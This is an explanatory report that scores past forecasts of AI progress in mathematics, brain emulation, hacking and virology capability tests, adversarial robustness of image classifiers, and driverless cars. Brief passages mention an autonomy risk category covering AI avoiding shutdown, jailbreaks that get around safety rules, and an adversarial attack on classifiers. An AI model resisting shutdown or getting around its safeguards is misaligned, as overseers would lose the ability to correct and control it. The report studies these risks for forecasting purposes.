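An AI system solved one in September 2026, 28 years ahead of that date. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) announced a proof about the equations that describe how fluids flow. Mathematicians had wondered for roughly 90 years whether a smooth flow can break down. The proof shows that it can, because a fluid that starts at rest and is pushed by a smooth force can develop a singularity in finite time. This happens as a vortex stretches and its core shrinks while spinning ever faster. The Pioneer's *OpenAI says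 its AI has solved the Navier-Stokes Millennium Prize problem* (2026) reports that up to 10,000 AI agents ran at once for about 88 hours and exchanged 2.7 million messages, at a cost of millions of dollars.

Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, had been working on closely related problems for nearly a year, with help from AI. Buckmaster asked whether OpenAI had trained its model on their drafts. OpenAI replied that its researchers and agents had not seen the work before its release, but that it couldn't rule out that de-identified data from the pair's use of its products had improved its models. The dispute is about credit and hardly affects the date. In November, again with heavy use of AI, the pair published their own, stronger result, in which the fluid breaks down without any outside force.

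In September, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, declared that language models could now solve major outstanding problems in many fields. Their declaration, published in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (Tao, 2026), was mainly a protest against AI companies' use of such problems as benchmarks. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) reports that OpenAI released 377 results in October, most of them from a single prompt.

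On 20 November, Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Anthropic's Claude. Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859 that all the zeros of the zeta function (the points where it equals zero) lie on a single line, apart from one well-understood family. These zeros determine how the prime numbers are distributed. Alpöge's proof covers the generalised hypothesis, which extends Riemann's to a large class of related functions.

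He published it only as code in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a mathematical argument. Williams (2026) points out in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* that the code runs to 17 million lines, probably more Lean than people had ever written.

The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof a day later, after four checks. Experts had already vetted the formal statement of the hypothesis in Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics. Dozens of people compiled the code without errors. Two independent tools confirmed that the final theorem exactly matches Mathlib's statement, and several separately written checkers accepted the whole proof. Two of those checkers come with a formal proof that they cannot accept a false proof.

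Checking the code of a formal proof doesn't show why the theorem is true. Tao (2026), in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, ranked three AI-assisted results of 20 November by how well people had understood them, and put the Riemann proof last. The check also doesn't show that a written account of the same result is correct. Torres describes a paper by Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen showing that OpenAI's Lean proof for Navier–Stokes doesn't correspond to its written proof. But the checked code is enough to settle a forecast about whether AI would solve the problem.

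In 2025, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) had estimated the chance of a slightly easier event, that AI would "solve or substantially assist in solving" a Millennium Prize problem. The median expert gave it a 10% chance by 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040 (*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, 2025). Superforecasters and the public gave similar answers. The experts disagreed widely, and a quarter of them put the chance by 2030 at 50% or more.

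The table sets these forecasts side by side. The LEAP date assumes that the panel's probability rises evenly between 2030 and 2040.

| Event | Forecasters | Median year | Outcome | Years too late |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Theorems worthy of a top journal | AI researchers, 2016 | 2066 | 2026 | 40 |
| Theorems worthy of a top journal | AI researchers, 2022 | 2037 | 2026 | 11 |
| Olympiad gold | Superforecasters, 2022 | 2035 | 2025 | 10 |
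| Olympiad gold | Domain experts, 2022 | 2030 | 2025 | 5 |
| Major open problem solved | AI researchers, 2024 | about 2054 | 2026 | 28 |
| Millennium problem solved or assisted | LEAP experts, 2025 | about 2038 | 2026 | 12 |

Every forecast date is at least five years too late. Later forecasts weren't reliably more accurate, since the researchers asked in 2024 missed by more than the 2022 groups did, although they were forecasting a harder event. A single event that LEAP's experts gave a 10% chance would prove little, but AI helped to solve a second Millennium problem within eleven weeks of the first, an outcome the panel must have thought even less likely.

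### Why mathematics moved so fast

Companies can train AI systems on tasks that a computer can mark. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model's successful attempts, works only if marking is quick and hard to fool. A program can check a calculation against the known answer, and the proof checker Lean can verify a proof. To learn laundry by reinforcement learning, a robot has to fold real clothes in real time, and something has to judge the result.

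Automatic checking also helps after training, because a computer can discard the failures when thousands of agents try bad ideas, and people can trust a proof that nobody has read. An independent checker went through the full Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in less than 28 minutes (Sutherland 2026, *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*). Torres recounts that on the day Alpöge announced the proof, Ravi Vakil of Stanford University posted a 940-page attempt at the same hypothesis that Alessandro Masullo had written without AI. An expert had been reading the draft for months. Within about eight hours, readers using AI models had reported problems in it.

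The 32 milestones of 2016 only partly support this explanation. StarCraft and Angry Birds came late by Alexander's grading, even though a computer can score both perfectly. The history essay milestone came on time, although no program can reliably mark such an essay. Some game milestones fit the explanation because they rule out the long practice that automatic scoring makes easy. The Atari milestone, for example, allows only 20 minutes of training.

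Automatic checking alone can't explain the timing either. Lean was more than ten years old by 2026, and Plus Maths' *AI versus mathematics?* dates AI's ability to solve some of the hardest problems to around mid-May that year. Google's Olympiad system wrote its proofs in ordinary language, and human graders marked them. More likely, language models became good enough to produce promising arguments, and automatic checking then let companies improve them quickly. Laundry folding had no automatic checking, and probably no company cared about Angry Birds.

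Some forecasters knew about automatic checking. Christiano and Yudkowsky were discussing a challenge whose original rules required Olympiad proofs in Lean. Todd followed AI's progress on FrontierMath, whose answers a computer can check, but gave only a 7% chance that AI would solve a Millennium-type problem by the end of 2027. He had expected a wider gap between solving hard problems with known answers and producing new ideas. The AI Impacts dates come without reasons, so it is unclear how many of those researchers had considered automatic checking.

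Even people who knew about the mechanism evidently did not predict how far it would go. On 1 September 2026, OpenAI set its agents to work on all six remaining Millennium problems, using a model it knew was much better at mathematics than any it had released. "We didn't expect it to solve any," the OpenAI researcher Noam Brown said a week later.

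## Understanding and simulating the brain

Forecasters underestimated AI in mathematics, but the best-known forecasts about the brain predicted progress too soon. In 1998 Christof Koch bet that researchers would find the neural basis of consciousness within 25 years, and in 2009 Henry Markram said he could simulate a human brain within ten. Neither happened on time. Meanwhile, researchers mapped far more neurons than before, and computers became powerful enough to run simplified simulations almost as large as a human brain. Forecasts about what data researchers will collect, what simulations they will run and which brain functions they will explain should be scored separately.

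### A human brain by 2019

Markram, a neuroscientist at the Swiss Federal Institute of Technology in Lausanne, made his claim at the TEDGlobal conference in Oxford on 22 July 2009. He said "We can do it within 10 years" and promised to send a hologram to talk to the audience if he succeeded. *The Human Brain Project Hasn’t Lived Up to Its Promise* (2019) pointed out on the tenth anniversary that he had not succeeded.

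A more generous count would start in 2013, when the European Commission launched the Human Brain Project, which Markram had founded, and would move the deadline to 2023. Upworthy Science's *How the Human Brain Project Built a Mind of its Own* also gives 2023 as the project's target for simulating an entire human brain, which the project missed.

The project also received only €607 million of the promised €1 billion. But Scientific American's *Scientists Tried to Re-create an Entire Human Brain in a Computer* describes more modest aims at launch, to build tools and infrastructure for studying the brain and its diseases. The project did much better by that standard. The Human Brain Project's *Pioneering Digital Neuroscience* counts 3,137 publications and 155 participating institutions in 19 countries. EBRAINS's *Independent expert report* says that a panel of experts evaluated the project for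 the European Commission and reached a strongly positive verdict, though EBRAINS is the project's successor. Markram's forecast was wrong in either case, but whether the project failed depends on which aim it is judged by.

In 2015 the project released a model of about 30,000 rodent neurons, roughly one for every three million neurons in a human brain. Many neuroscientists doubted that a bigger model would have helped. Anne Churchland of Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory, quoted in Futurism's *Oversold Science*, said she could do her work with hundreds of thousands of simulated neurons and didn't see what she would gain from 70 billion.

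Markram himself had attacked a rival for confusing size with realism. According to Scientific American, Dharmendra Modha of IBM announced in November 2009 that his team had simulated a cat's brain, and the team won a major computing prize for the work. Markram called the claim an "outright deception of the public" in a letter to many reporters, reproduced in Scientific American's *Another Perspective on Massive Brain Simulations*. A program can simulate as many neurons as a cat has without connecting them as a cat's brain does.

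Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, use "emulation" only for a model that reproduces a brain's internal causes and so behaves like the original for the same reasons. A simulation only has to match the outputs. They report that large clusters of graphics chips have run simulations approaching the size of a human brain, with much simplified neurons. A forecast of simulation size could therefore have been nearly right by 2025, even though nobody has emulated a human brain, or even a mouse's.

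### A case of wine

Koch, a neuroscientist, made his bet with the philosopher David Chalmers in a bar in Bremen, for a case of fine wine. Twenty years later neither could remember the exact terms. Per Snaprud, a journalist who had interviewed Chalmers the day after the bet, found his tape of the interview and described it in New Scientist (2018). To win, Koch needed researchers to link consciousness to "a small set of neurons characterised by a small list of intrinsic properties". An intrinsic property could be, for example, a neuron's firing pattern or the genes that control which chemical signals it produces.

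By 2018 the leading theories were about networks instead of special neurons. Koch proposed that a "hot zone" at the back of the cortex might still qualify, partly because its neurons are densely interconnected. Chalmers objected that this was a property of the network, and Koch conceded that he was unlikely to win. Part of his mistake in 1998 was to bet on one kind of answer, because he could have lost even if neuroscientists had made a lot of progress by 2023.

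Later accounts worded the bet differently. Scientific American's *A 25-Year-Old Bet about Consciousness Has Finally Been Settled* says researchers had to discover a "clear" neural pattern underlying consciousness. Leiter Reports' *Chalmers/Koch bet regarding consciousness* (2023) says they had to discover the mechanism by which neurons produce it, which is much harder, since a pattern can always accompany an experience without explaining it. The difference didn't affect the result. The two men publicly settled the bet in Chalmers's favour on 23 June 2023. According to Upworthy, Koch paid up and offered double or nothing on finding a brain marker of consciousness by 2048.

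### Wiring diagrams

Progress in mapping brains is easier to measure. A connectome is a map of an animal's neurons and the synapses between them. To make one, researchers preserve the brain with chemicals, cut it into slices a few tens of nanometres thick and image each slice with an electron microscope. Software traces the neurons from slice to slice, and people correct its mistakes.

The table uses figures from Zanichelli and colleagues, except for the 2026 map.

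| | Wiring mapped | Neurons recorded at once | What models can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roundworm | All 302 neurons, 1986 | About half | Reproduce some behaviours |
| Adult fruit fly | Female brain, 2024; male brain and nerve cord, 2026 | Tens of thousands | Predict some responses in feeding and grooming |
| Larval zebrafish | Whole brain imaged, corrections under way | About 80% of the brain | Predict activity in a circuit that controls the eyes |
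| Mouse | One cubic millimetre of cortex, 2025 | About a million, or 1% of the brain | Imitate pieces of cortex |

Google and its partners published the male fly map on 3 September 2026. *A connectomics milestone* (Januszewski and Jain, 2026) calls it the largest brain map to date, and WebWire's *World-first map of a male fly brain a win for neuroscience* puts it at 166,700 neurons. The cubic millimetre of mouse cortex contains about 120,000 neurons and 523 million synapses. It is only 0.2% of the mouse's brain, and people have corrected the tracing of only a small fraction of its neurons.

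The main forecast to compare with this record is *Whole Brain Emulation*, a roadmap by the Oxford researchers Sandberg and Bostrom (2008). They thought it was "entirely feasible" to obtain detailed anatomical data on a small brain but set no deadline, so the 2024 fly map was neither early nor late. They also expected that researchers could map the exact connections within small columns of cortex "in the very near future". If the mouse map is the first fair test of that forecast, it came 17 years later, which is late on any ordinary reading of the phrase.

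In their roadmap, they also outlined a trial experiment that would trace about a hundred neurons through 10 cubic millimetres of a cat's or monkey's visual cortex, and called it potentially feasible in the near term. In 2025 researchers were still working towards their first maps of a volume that size, but they were trying to trace everything in it, which is much harder.

The cost of mapping has fallen from about $16,500 per neuron for the original worm map to roughly $100 in recent zebrafish projects. At $100 per neuron, mapping a mouse's roughly 100 million neurons would still cost $10 billion, and mammalian neurons are larger and harder to trace.

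### From a map to a working brain

Researchers have had the wiring diagram of the worm C. elegans for 40 years and still can't emulate its 302 neurons. The diagram shows which neurons connect, but it leaves out much of what determines how strongly one neuron affects another, and it doesn't show how chemicals circulating in the brain change those effects. Recording the neurons' activity helps, but several models can often fit the same recordings. To choose between them, researchers need to switch particular neurons on and off and see what changes.

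In 2008 Sandberg and Bostrom saw no obstacle to trying to emulate an invertebrate immediately. They argued that engineers could copy a brain without understanding how it produces thought, if they knew enough about its parts and the rules for how those parts interact. This may still be right, but engineers first have to know which details matter. Sandberg and Bostrom listed that as an open question, yet they expected the most likely obstacles to be computing power and money for scanning. Zanichelli and colleagues consider the shortage of suitable data a more fundamental limit than hardware, and describe working out a neuron's function from its structure as an unsolved problem.

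The roadmap's more cautious computing forecast held up well. The roadmap estimated that simulating a human brain as a network of simple spiking neurons would take 10¹⁸ operations per second. A $1 million computer would reach that speed in 2019 if prices fell as they had for supercomputers, or in 2042 if they fell as they had for ordinary machines. The 2019 date was far too early. For a $1 billion project, the slower trend gave a date of about 2023, and Frontier, an American supercomputer that cost about $600 million, passed 10¹⁸ operations per second in 2022.

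In March 2026 a startup, Eon Systems, announced that it had emulated a fruit fly. The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly* describes a model of more than 125,000 neurons that drives a virtual body and produces several behaviours. Kenneth Hayworth, a neuroscientist who attended the workshop behind the 2008 roadmap, called the company's video misleading. The field has no standard test for an emulation, so a forecast that someone would emulate a fly by 2026 would be hard to resolve.

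### Kurzweil on computers and brains

Ray Kurzweil, an inventor and futurist, has forecast both the price of computation and the understanding of the brain, so his record on the two can be compared. In 1999 he predicted that by 2019 a personal computer costing about $6,000 in 2019 money would perform 20 million billion calculations a second, his estimate for a human brain. The critical blog Future and Cosmos (2019) compared this prediction with an Apple computer and found it about 1,000 times too high. If calculations per dollar grow by about 35% a year, as they have recently for AI chips, closing that gap takes 23 years. Separate graphics cards offered more calculations per dollar than the Apple machine, so the real error was probably smaller, though still large.

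Kurzweil's claims about brain data were also too high. In the Kurzweil Library's *How My Predictions Are Faring*, he wrote that the resolution of brain scans and the amount of data on the brain were doubling every year. Doubling every year from 2008 to 2025 would have multiplied each by about 130,000. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that the rate at which researchers can record neurons' activity grew about a hundredfold over that period, though this covers only one kind of brain data.

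Forecasts about explaining the brain are harder to score. Kurzweil wrote in 1999 that by 2019 researchers would have made significant progress in reverse-engineering the brain and would be starting to understand its algorithms, which almost any outcome could satisfy. He has been more definite about when there will be a functioning artificial brain, telling O'Keefe (2013), in *Can we reverse-engineer the brain?*, "I've consistently said 2029." That is three years away, and a human brain has about 500,000 times as many neurons as the largest complete map. But he could still be right without anyone reverse-engineering a real brain, if an AI system that matches people at most tasks counts as an artificial one.

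Assessments of Kurzweil's whole record vary just as widely. He counted 102 of his 108 predictions for 2009 as correct, or 127 of 147 on a longer list. Independent assessors in *Assessing Kurzweil* put the share below half. Another 34 volunteers graded 105 of his statements about 2019 and marked about half as false and a further 15% as weakly false. Luu, who has scored several futurists, puts his accuracy at 7%. Kurzweil was too early on both hardware and the brain, so his record doesn't show that he was good at forecasting the first and bad at forecasting the second, though only the size of the hardware error is reasonably clear.

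### What neuroscientists expect

Markram, Koch and Kurzweil are famous partly for their bold claims, so they may not be typical. The best check is a survey of 312 neuroscientists from autumn 2024. In *What are memories made of?*, Zeleznikow-Johnston, Kendziorra and McKenzie (2025) asked them when someone would first emulate a roundworm, a mouse and a human so closely that the emulation's behaviour was indistinguishable from the original's.

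| | 10% chance | 50% chance | 90% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roundworm | 2035 | 2045 | 2055 |
| Mouse | 2045 | 2065 | 2095 |
| Human | 2075 | 2125 | 2200 |

These are median answers, and respondents had to choose from a short list of years. Of the people the survey reached, only 12% of the memory specialists and 7% of the other neuroscientists responded.

The forecasts are far more cautious than the famous claims. Sandberg and Bostrom thought human brain emulation should be possible before 2050 if modelling neurons' electrical behaviour was enough, and emulation of simple mammals one to two decades earlier. Sandberg later ran 100,000 random scenarios in which emulation required computers, scanning and neuroscience to be ready. The median arrival date was 2064, assuming emulation ever happens (Sandberg (2014), in *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development*).

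None of the dates forecast in the survey has arrived yet, so it can't show whether neuroscientists as a group forecast too early or too late. Its respondents had also seen Markram's deadline pass, so a survey in 2009 might have given much earlier dates.

### Why explanations may come late

A forecaster can estimate how long a connectome will take from the speed of slicing, imaging and tracing, but there is no such list of steps for explaining the brain. Sandberg called neuroscience the hardest part of his model to estimate, because nobody can tell which past projects it resembles until much of the work is done. In his main run, computers were the last requirement to be met in 56% of scenarios and neuroscience in 35%, but neuroscience came last in 51% with a different set of historical computing prices. A forecaster who counts only the known steps will tend to give dates that are too early.

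Memory is an example of a missing step. In the 2024 survey, 70.5% of respondents agreed that the brain stores long-term memories mainly in the connections between neurons and the strengths of those connections. But they didn't agree on which physical details a scan would have to capture to read a memory. Biologists know how three letters of DNA specify one building block of a protein, but neuroscientists have no equivalent rule for memory.

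The prospect of funding may also encourage researchers to predict early dates. The European Commission chose the Human Brain Project as one of two large research programmes four years after Markram's promise, and a proposal to simulate the brain by 2100 would probably have been less attractive. Funding can't explain Koch's error, since he bet only wine.

The famous claims are also weak evidence that neuroscientists usually expect explanations too early, because the sample is small and selective. One side of any bet must lose, and Chalmers correctly forecast the same event that Koch got wrong. Journalists revisit bold promises on their tenth anniversary but rarely revisit cautious ones. The worm is better evidence for a narrower claim, that a complete map doesn't make it possible to predict when an explanation will follow.

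AI has advanced without researchers first understanding or simulating the brain. Kurzweil expected that by 2019 engineers would be designing neural networks using findings from brain scans. Artificial neural networks do borrow a basic idea from biology, but companies built today's language models without understanding the brain or, in much detail, how the models themselves work. In 2008 Sandberg and Bostrom thought progress toward brain emulation would be easier to track than progress toward AI, because nobody had a clear measure of how far away AI was. They also warned that AI might arrive first. AI is now speeding up brain mapping, since the software that traces neurons through microscope images relies on it.

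## Dangerous capabilities and protective measures

Forecasters have tried to predict when AI systems will be able to help with cyberattacks or biological weapons and, less often, how well developers will protect those systems against attack and misuse. In Jacob Steinhardt's 2021 contest, scores rose faster than forecast on the three benchmarks that measured ability and more slowly on the one related to safety, which measured robustness. Steinhardt found this somewhat worrying. Since then, forecasters have mostly underestimated AI's scores on tests of dangerous skills but greatly overestimated how much AI would help beginners in a laboratory. The contest's robustness question is still almost the only numerical forecast about safety that has come due.

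### Hacking competitions

The tasks in Cybench come from professional hacking competitions, where competitors look for weaknesses in software such as web applications. AI Digest asked its survey respondents to forecast the best score at the end of 2025 in the "unguided" setting, where a system has to complete each task without a list of intermediate steps. The median forecast was 62%, and the outcome was 82%. In log-odds, the forecast was 1.03 too low, nearly twice the survey's next-largest benchmark miss. Epoch AI counts 130 valid 80% confidence ranges for this question, and 70% of them contained the outcome, so the result was only moderately surprising.

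The outdated starting value of 35% accounts for about two fifths of the forecast error. If respondents had expected the same gain in log-odds from the correct figure of 45%, they would have forecast 71%.

A few dozen respondents explained their forecasts. Some thought the tasks were hard and did not extrapolate from the trend in scores. Many expected AI companies to avoid publishing high scores, because a model that is good at hacking attracts scrutiny. They overestimated this reluctance, so part of their error came from misjudging what companies would disclose rather than what AI could do.

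### OpenAI's ratings of its own models

Survey respondents also forecast whether OpenAI would raise its official risk ratings during 2025. Under a 2023 framework, the company rated its models' risk as low, medium, high or critical in four areas. One of these areas, autonomy, covers abilities such as self-improvement and avoiding shutdown.

| Area | Rise in question | Median probability | Outcome |
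|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | Low to medium | 60% | Rose |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear | Medium to high | 30% | Rose |
| Autonomy | Low to medium | 65% | Rose |
| Persuasion | Medium to high | 40% | No result |

The three settled forecasts have an average Brier score of 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 from answering 50% every time. If the events were independent, the forecasts would imply a 12% chance that all three would happen. They were probably not independent, since one strong model could raise every rating, so the chance could have been as high as 30%. The forecasts were somewhat low, but an outcome with a 12% to 30% chance isn't strong evidence of bias.

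The biological forecast was the only one that gave the actual outcome less than a 50% chance. A model could meet OpenAI's definition of "high" either by enabling an expert to develop a new kind of threat or by giving meaningful help to someone with only basic training in a relevant field. Many respondents argued that the first was unlikely, and Epoch AI thinks they were right. But they also doubted the second, which OpenAI's GPT-5.2 seems to have met, in Epoch AI's view.

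A company's own rating is a poor way to check forecasts like these. OpenAI wrote the definitions and decided whether its models met them. It could have delayed a higher rating to avoid scrutiny, or adopted one early out of caution. Anyone forecasting the rating therefore had to predict both the models' capabilities and the company's behaviour, and some respondents expected OpenAI to under-report.

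OpenAI also changed the framework while the forecasts were open. It dropped persuasion as a category in April 2025, so nobody can score the forecast for it. The ratings are also coarse, so a rise from medium to high could reflect a very large improvement or a small one in a model that was already near the threshold.

### A virology test

The Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) is a clearer measure. Each question describes a problem with a laboratory experiment, and the AI system has to work out which factors matter and what to change, according to a speaker in *The State and the Science of AI-Bio Evals*.

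The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* reports predictions by 46 experts and 22 superforecasters of when AI would reach certain levels on tests like this one. The experts included staff of leading molecular biology laboratories and researchers at think tanks. More than three quarters had a doctorate, and 59% had experience in both biosecurity and laboratory work. The forecasts were part of a larger exercise on how thirteen possible AI capabilities would change the risk of an epidemic.

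In *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, the median respondent expected AI to match the best of five teams of virologists on the VCT only after 2030. The institute and SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, then compared virologists with current models. They found that OpenAI's o3 had already matched the best team by April 2025, within months of the survey and at least five years earlier than the median forecast.

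AI has probably also reached the study's threshold for long written answers about biological threats. Most experts had expected AI to gain the various capabilities between 2030 and 2040.

The respondents may not have known how close AI already was to matching the best team. OpenAI's GPT-4o, released in 2024, could match the median virologist on questions in the virologist's own specialty. Anyone who knew this would only have had to forecast the step from a typical specialist to the best team, which is much easier to imagine happening in a year or two.

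The size of the error also depends on the choice of test. Leading models now score far above expert virologists on the VCT, but in 2026 OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex scored 43.8% on ProtocolQA, another test of laboratory troubleshooting, below the experts' 54%. If the institute had chosen that test, the forecast dates might still look reasonable.

### Beginners in a laboratory

Active Site, a non-profit that evaluates AI in biology, ran a randomised trial in the summer of 2025 to test whether AI models can help people carry out experiments, rather than just answer questions about them. It gave 153 novices eight weeks, laboratory materials and minimal instructions. One group could use the internet, and the other could also use several AI models, some without their usual biosecurity safeguards. The main outcome was the share of people who completed three core tasks, which were growing human cells,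 assembling pieces of DNA and producing a virus.

*How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, gives the median forecasts that 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists made before the results were known.

| | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% |
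| All 77 forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| Outcome | 6.6% | 5.2% |

Forecasters expected AI to more than double the success rate, but the groups' success rates did not differ significantly. These rates are imprecise because only about five people succeeded in one group and four in the other. Even so, four successes among about 77 people give a 95% range of roughly 1% to 13%, so chance alone can't explain the gap between that result and the median forecast of 27%.

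The virologists knew the most about the work, but their median forecasts were the least accurate. The biosecurity experts' medians were more accurate than the virologists' but less accurate than the superforecasters'. Each group was so small that the differences could be partly due to chance. The virologists may have erred because they underestimated how hard the tasks are for someone who has never done them. Their forecast for the group without AI was more than four times too high.

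People therefore expected AI to take years longer than it did to match virologists on a written test, but they also expected AI systems from the same few months to give novices much more practical help than the novices got. The trial doesn't contradict OpenAI's later rating of GPT-5.2, because it used earlier models and covered only a few tasks. But it means that a rapid rise in test scores is weak evidence of an equally rapid rise in what novices can do with AI.

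After learning the results, 65 of the forecasters answered again. Their median forecast for the group with AI was 7% if researchers repeated the trial with 2026 models and 11% if they used 2030 models. These forecasts can't be checked until someone repeats the trial.

### Protecting image classifiers

The contest's safety-related question was about adversarial robustness, an AI system's ability to keep giving correct answers when someone alters its input to mislead it. The benchmark used CIFAR-10, a set of 60,000 small colour pictures in ten categories, such as frogs and trucks. The best classifiers label almost all of the unaltered test pictures correctly, but an attacker can make many of these classifiers fail with changes too slight for most people to notice.

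For a picture x with correct label y, the attacker looks for a change δ that makes the classifier's error as large as possible:

maximise L(f(x + δ), y), with no element of δ larger than 8/255

Here f is the classifier and L measures its error. Under the limit, the attacker can shift each colour value by at most 8 on a scale from 0 to 255. Robust accuracy is the share of pictures that the classifier still labels correctly after the attack.

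The usual defence is adversarial training, in which developers attack the training pictures in the same way and train the classifier to label them correctly. This takes a lot of computation because the attacker's search has to run again at every training step. With a ten-step search, each training step takes about nine times as much computation as an ordinary one, according to *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024).

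In August 2021 the Hypermind forecasters expected the best robust accuracy to be 70.4% on 30 June 2022. It was 66.6%, which was within their 90% range but towards the low end. The forecast was 0.18 too high in log-odds, a small error compared with that of the MATH benchmark forecast, which was 1.94 too low.

The forecasters had also predicted robust accuracy for 2023, 2024 and 2025, but Steinhardt's review of the second year, *AI forecasting two years in*, scored only MATH and MMLU. Researchers passed 70.4% robust accuracy during 2023, so the first forecast was six to eighteen months early.

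### Slow progress on robustness since 2022

The record rose to 71.1% in 2023 and 73.7% in 2024. Bartoldson and colleagues set the 2024 record with a classifier trained on 300 million synthetic images in the style of CIFAR-10.

In June 2026, *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* reported 76.4% for a modified version of the same classifier, which compares a picture's features with typical examples of each class. Accuracy on ordinary pictures fell from 93.7% to 91.9%.

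The 76.4% is probably slightly too high, because the unmodified classifier scored 74.1% in the same tests, compared with 73.7% originally. A more serious concern is that the new design makes it harder for standard attacks to find which way to change a picture, which can make a classifier seem safer than it is. The researchers designed stronger attacks to allow for this, but others may find better ones.

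If the latest figure is accurate, the record has risen by about 0.5 in log-odds in four years, while the best MATH score rose by 2.6 in log-odds in the contest's first year.

Bartoldson and colleagues offer an explanation for the slow rise. They trained classifiers of many sizes on different amounts and qualities of data, and fitted curves to the results. The curves level off at a robust accuracy of about 90%. They estimate that, even with unlimited perfect training pictures, matching people would take about 10³⁰ FLOP, roughly 2,000 times the estimated computation for xAI's Grok 4.

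In a small experiment, people also scored only about 90% on the altered pictures. In about a tenth of cases, the attack had changed the picture so much that its original label no longer fitted. A classifier as accurate as a person would therefore still score only about 90%, and a forecaster who treated 100% as the ceiling would have overestimated how far scores could rise.

### Interpretability goals

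Robustness researchers try to stop attacks from working, while interpretability researchers try to explain what happens inside an AI system. If interpretability research succeeds, developers may be able to find dangerous tendencies that ordinary tests miss.

The best-known dated goal is Anthropic's aim for interpretability to reliably detect most problems in models by 2027, which its chief executive, Dario Amodei, described in his April 2025 essay *The Urgency of Interpretability*. That deadline has not passed, so the goal is not yet evidence for or against forecasts of progress in safety.

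It will be hard to score even then. "By 2027" could mean the start of the year or the end. Scoring "most problems" requires a full list of problems, and nobody can list the ones that every method has missed. A fair test might have one team plant known faults in models and another team look for them, with an agreed pass mark. Success on planted faults still wouldn't guarantee success on faults that arise naturally. A company's goal may also be more ambitious than its leader's median forecast, which was also a problem with the chip industry's roadmap.

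### Do capability and safety forecasts err in opposite directions?

The results for Cybench, the virology test and the CIFAR-10 question fit the claim that people underestimate dangerous capabilities and overestimate safety, but the laboratory trial contradicts the part about capabilities. Forecasts of dangerous capabilities were too low for test scores and too high for what novices achieved with AI's help. Better general-purpose language models raised both the hacking and the virology scores, and probably OpenAI's ratings too, so these results are weaker evidence for the claim than several independent surprises would be.

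The second half depends almost entirely on one forecast, which was only slightly too high. In the same contest, the forecast for video recognition was too low by 0.12 in log-odds, an error of about the same size. One error this small is not enough to show a systematic bias in either direction.

Robustness on CIFAR-10 is also a narrow proxy for safety. Protecting a language model involves, among other things, teaching it to refuse dangerous requests and detecting misuse. A company could build an image classifier that resists tiny changes to its inputs and still protect its language models very poorly.

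Differences in research effort may explain some of the contrast. AI companies compete for the best scores in mathematics and programming, and they can sell models that are good at both. Bartoldson and colleagues, who work at a US government laboratory, used slightly more than 10²¹ FLOP to train their record-setting classifier, while Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4 took about 20,000 times as much. Forecasters could therefore have judged the difficulty of robustness correctly but misjudged how much anyone would spend on it. But the estimate of 10³⁰ FLOP suggests that spending more on larger training runs would not have been enough without better methods.

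Other collections of settled forecasts add little evidence. Prieto sorted the Metaculus tournament's questions into categories, but none was for safety. The State of AI Report (2026), an annual review of the field, grades its own predictions from earlier years. Three of its predictions from 2018 to 2024 concerned safety, and it graded two correct and one wrong. These grades show whether an event happened by the predicted date, but not whether the predictions tend to overestimate or underestimate safety.

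Some forecasts about protective measures may never be checkable. In the biosecurity study, the median expert thought that protection against jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safety rules) and legally required screening of synthetic DNA orders could together remove most of the epidemic risk that AI might add. The forecast is about a rare event in a hypothetical 2028, so even a year without an epidemic would be very weak evidence of whether the experts had judged the safeguards correctly.

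The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) answered more questions of this kind in May and June 2026, but none has resolved yet. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports that experts and superforecasters both gave a 50% chance that the US, UK or EU would restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. The median expert gave a 25% chance that this would happen by 2028.

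On 12 June, two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models. This didn't count because Anthropic had already released the models. If the question had been worded slightly differently, the suspension would have settled it years before the median forecast date, and the panel would have seemed to expect government action too late.

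LEAP's forecasts of cybercrime may provide an earlier indication. Americans reported losses of nearly $21 billion to the FBI in 2025, up from $10.3 billion in 2022. For 2026, the median expert forecast $25 billion if AI progress is slow through 2030 and $31 billion if it is rapid. If the recent trend continues, the total will be about $27 billion. Reported losses well above that would suggest that criminals are gaining on defenders, though they could also mean that more victims are reporting their losses.

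## Driverless cars and the replacement of radiologists

AI models matched the best virologists on a written test but gave beginners no measurable help in a laboratory. There was a similar gap in driving and radiology, where mistakes can kill. Company heads predicted driverless cars would be common by the early 2020s, and in 2016 the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said people should stop training radiologists. By late 2026, driverless taxis were running in 15 American cities but provided only about one in 10,000 car trips, and the number of radiologists had grown.

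### What company heads promised

| Forecaster | Forecast | Deadline | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mark Fields, Ford, 2016 | Ford will produce large numbers of cars without steering wheels or pedals for ride services | 2021 | Ford stopped funding its driverless-car partner in 2022 |
| John Zimmer, Lyft, 2016 | Driverless cars will provide most Lyft rides | 2021 | Lyft sold its self-driving division in 2021 |
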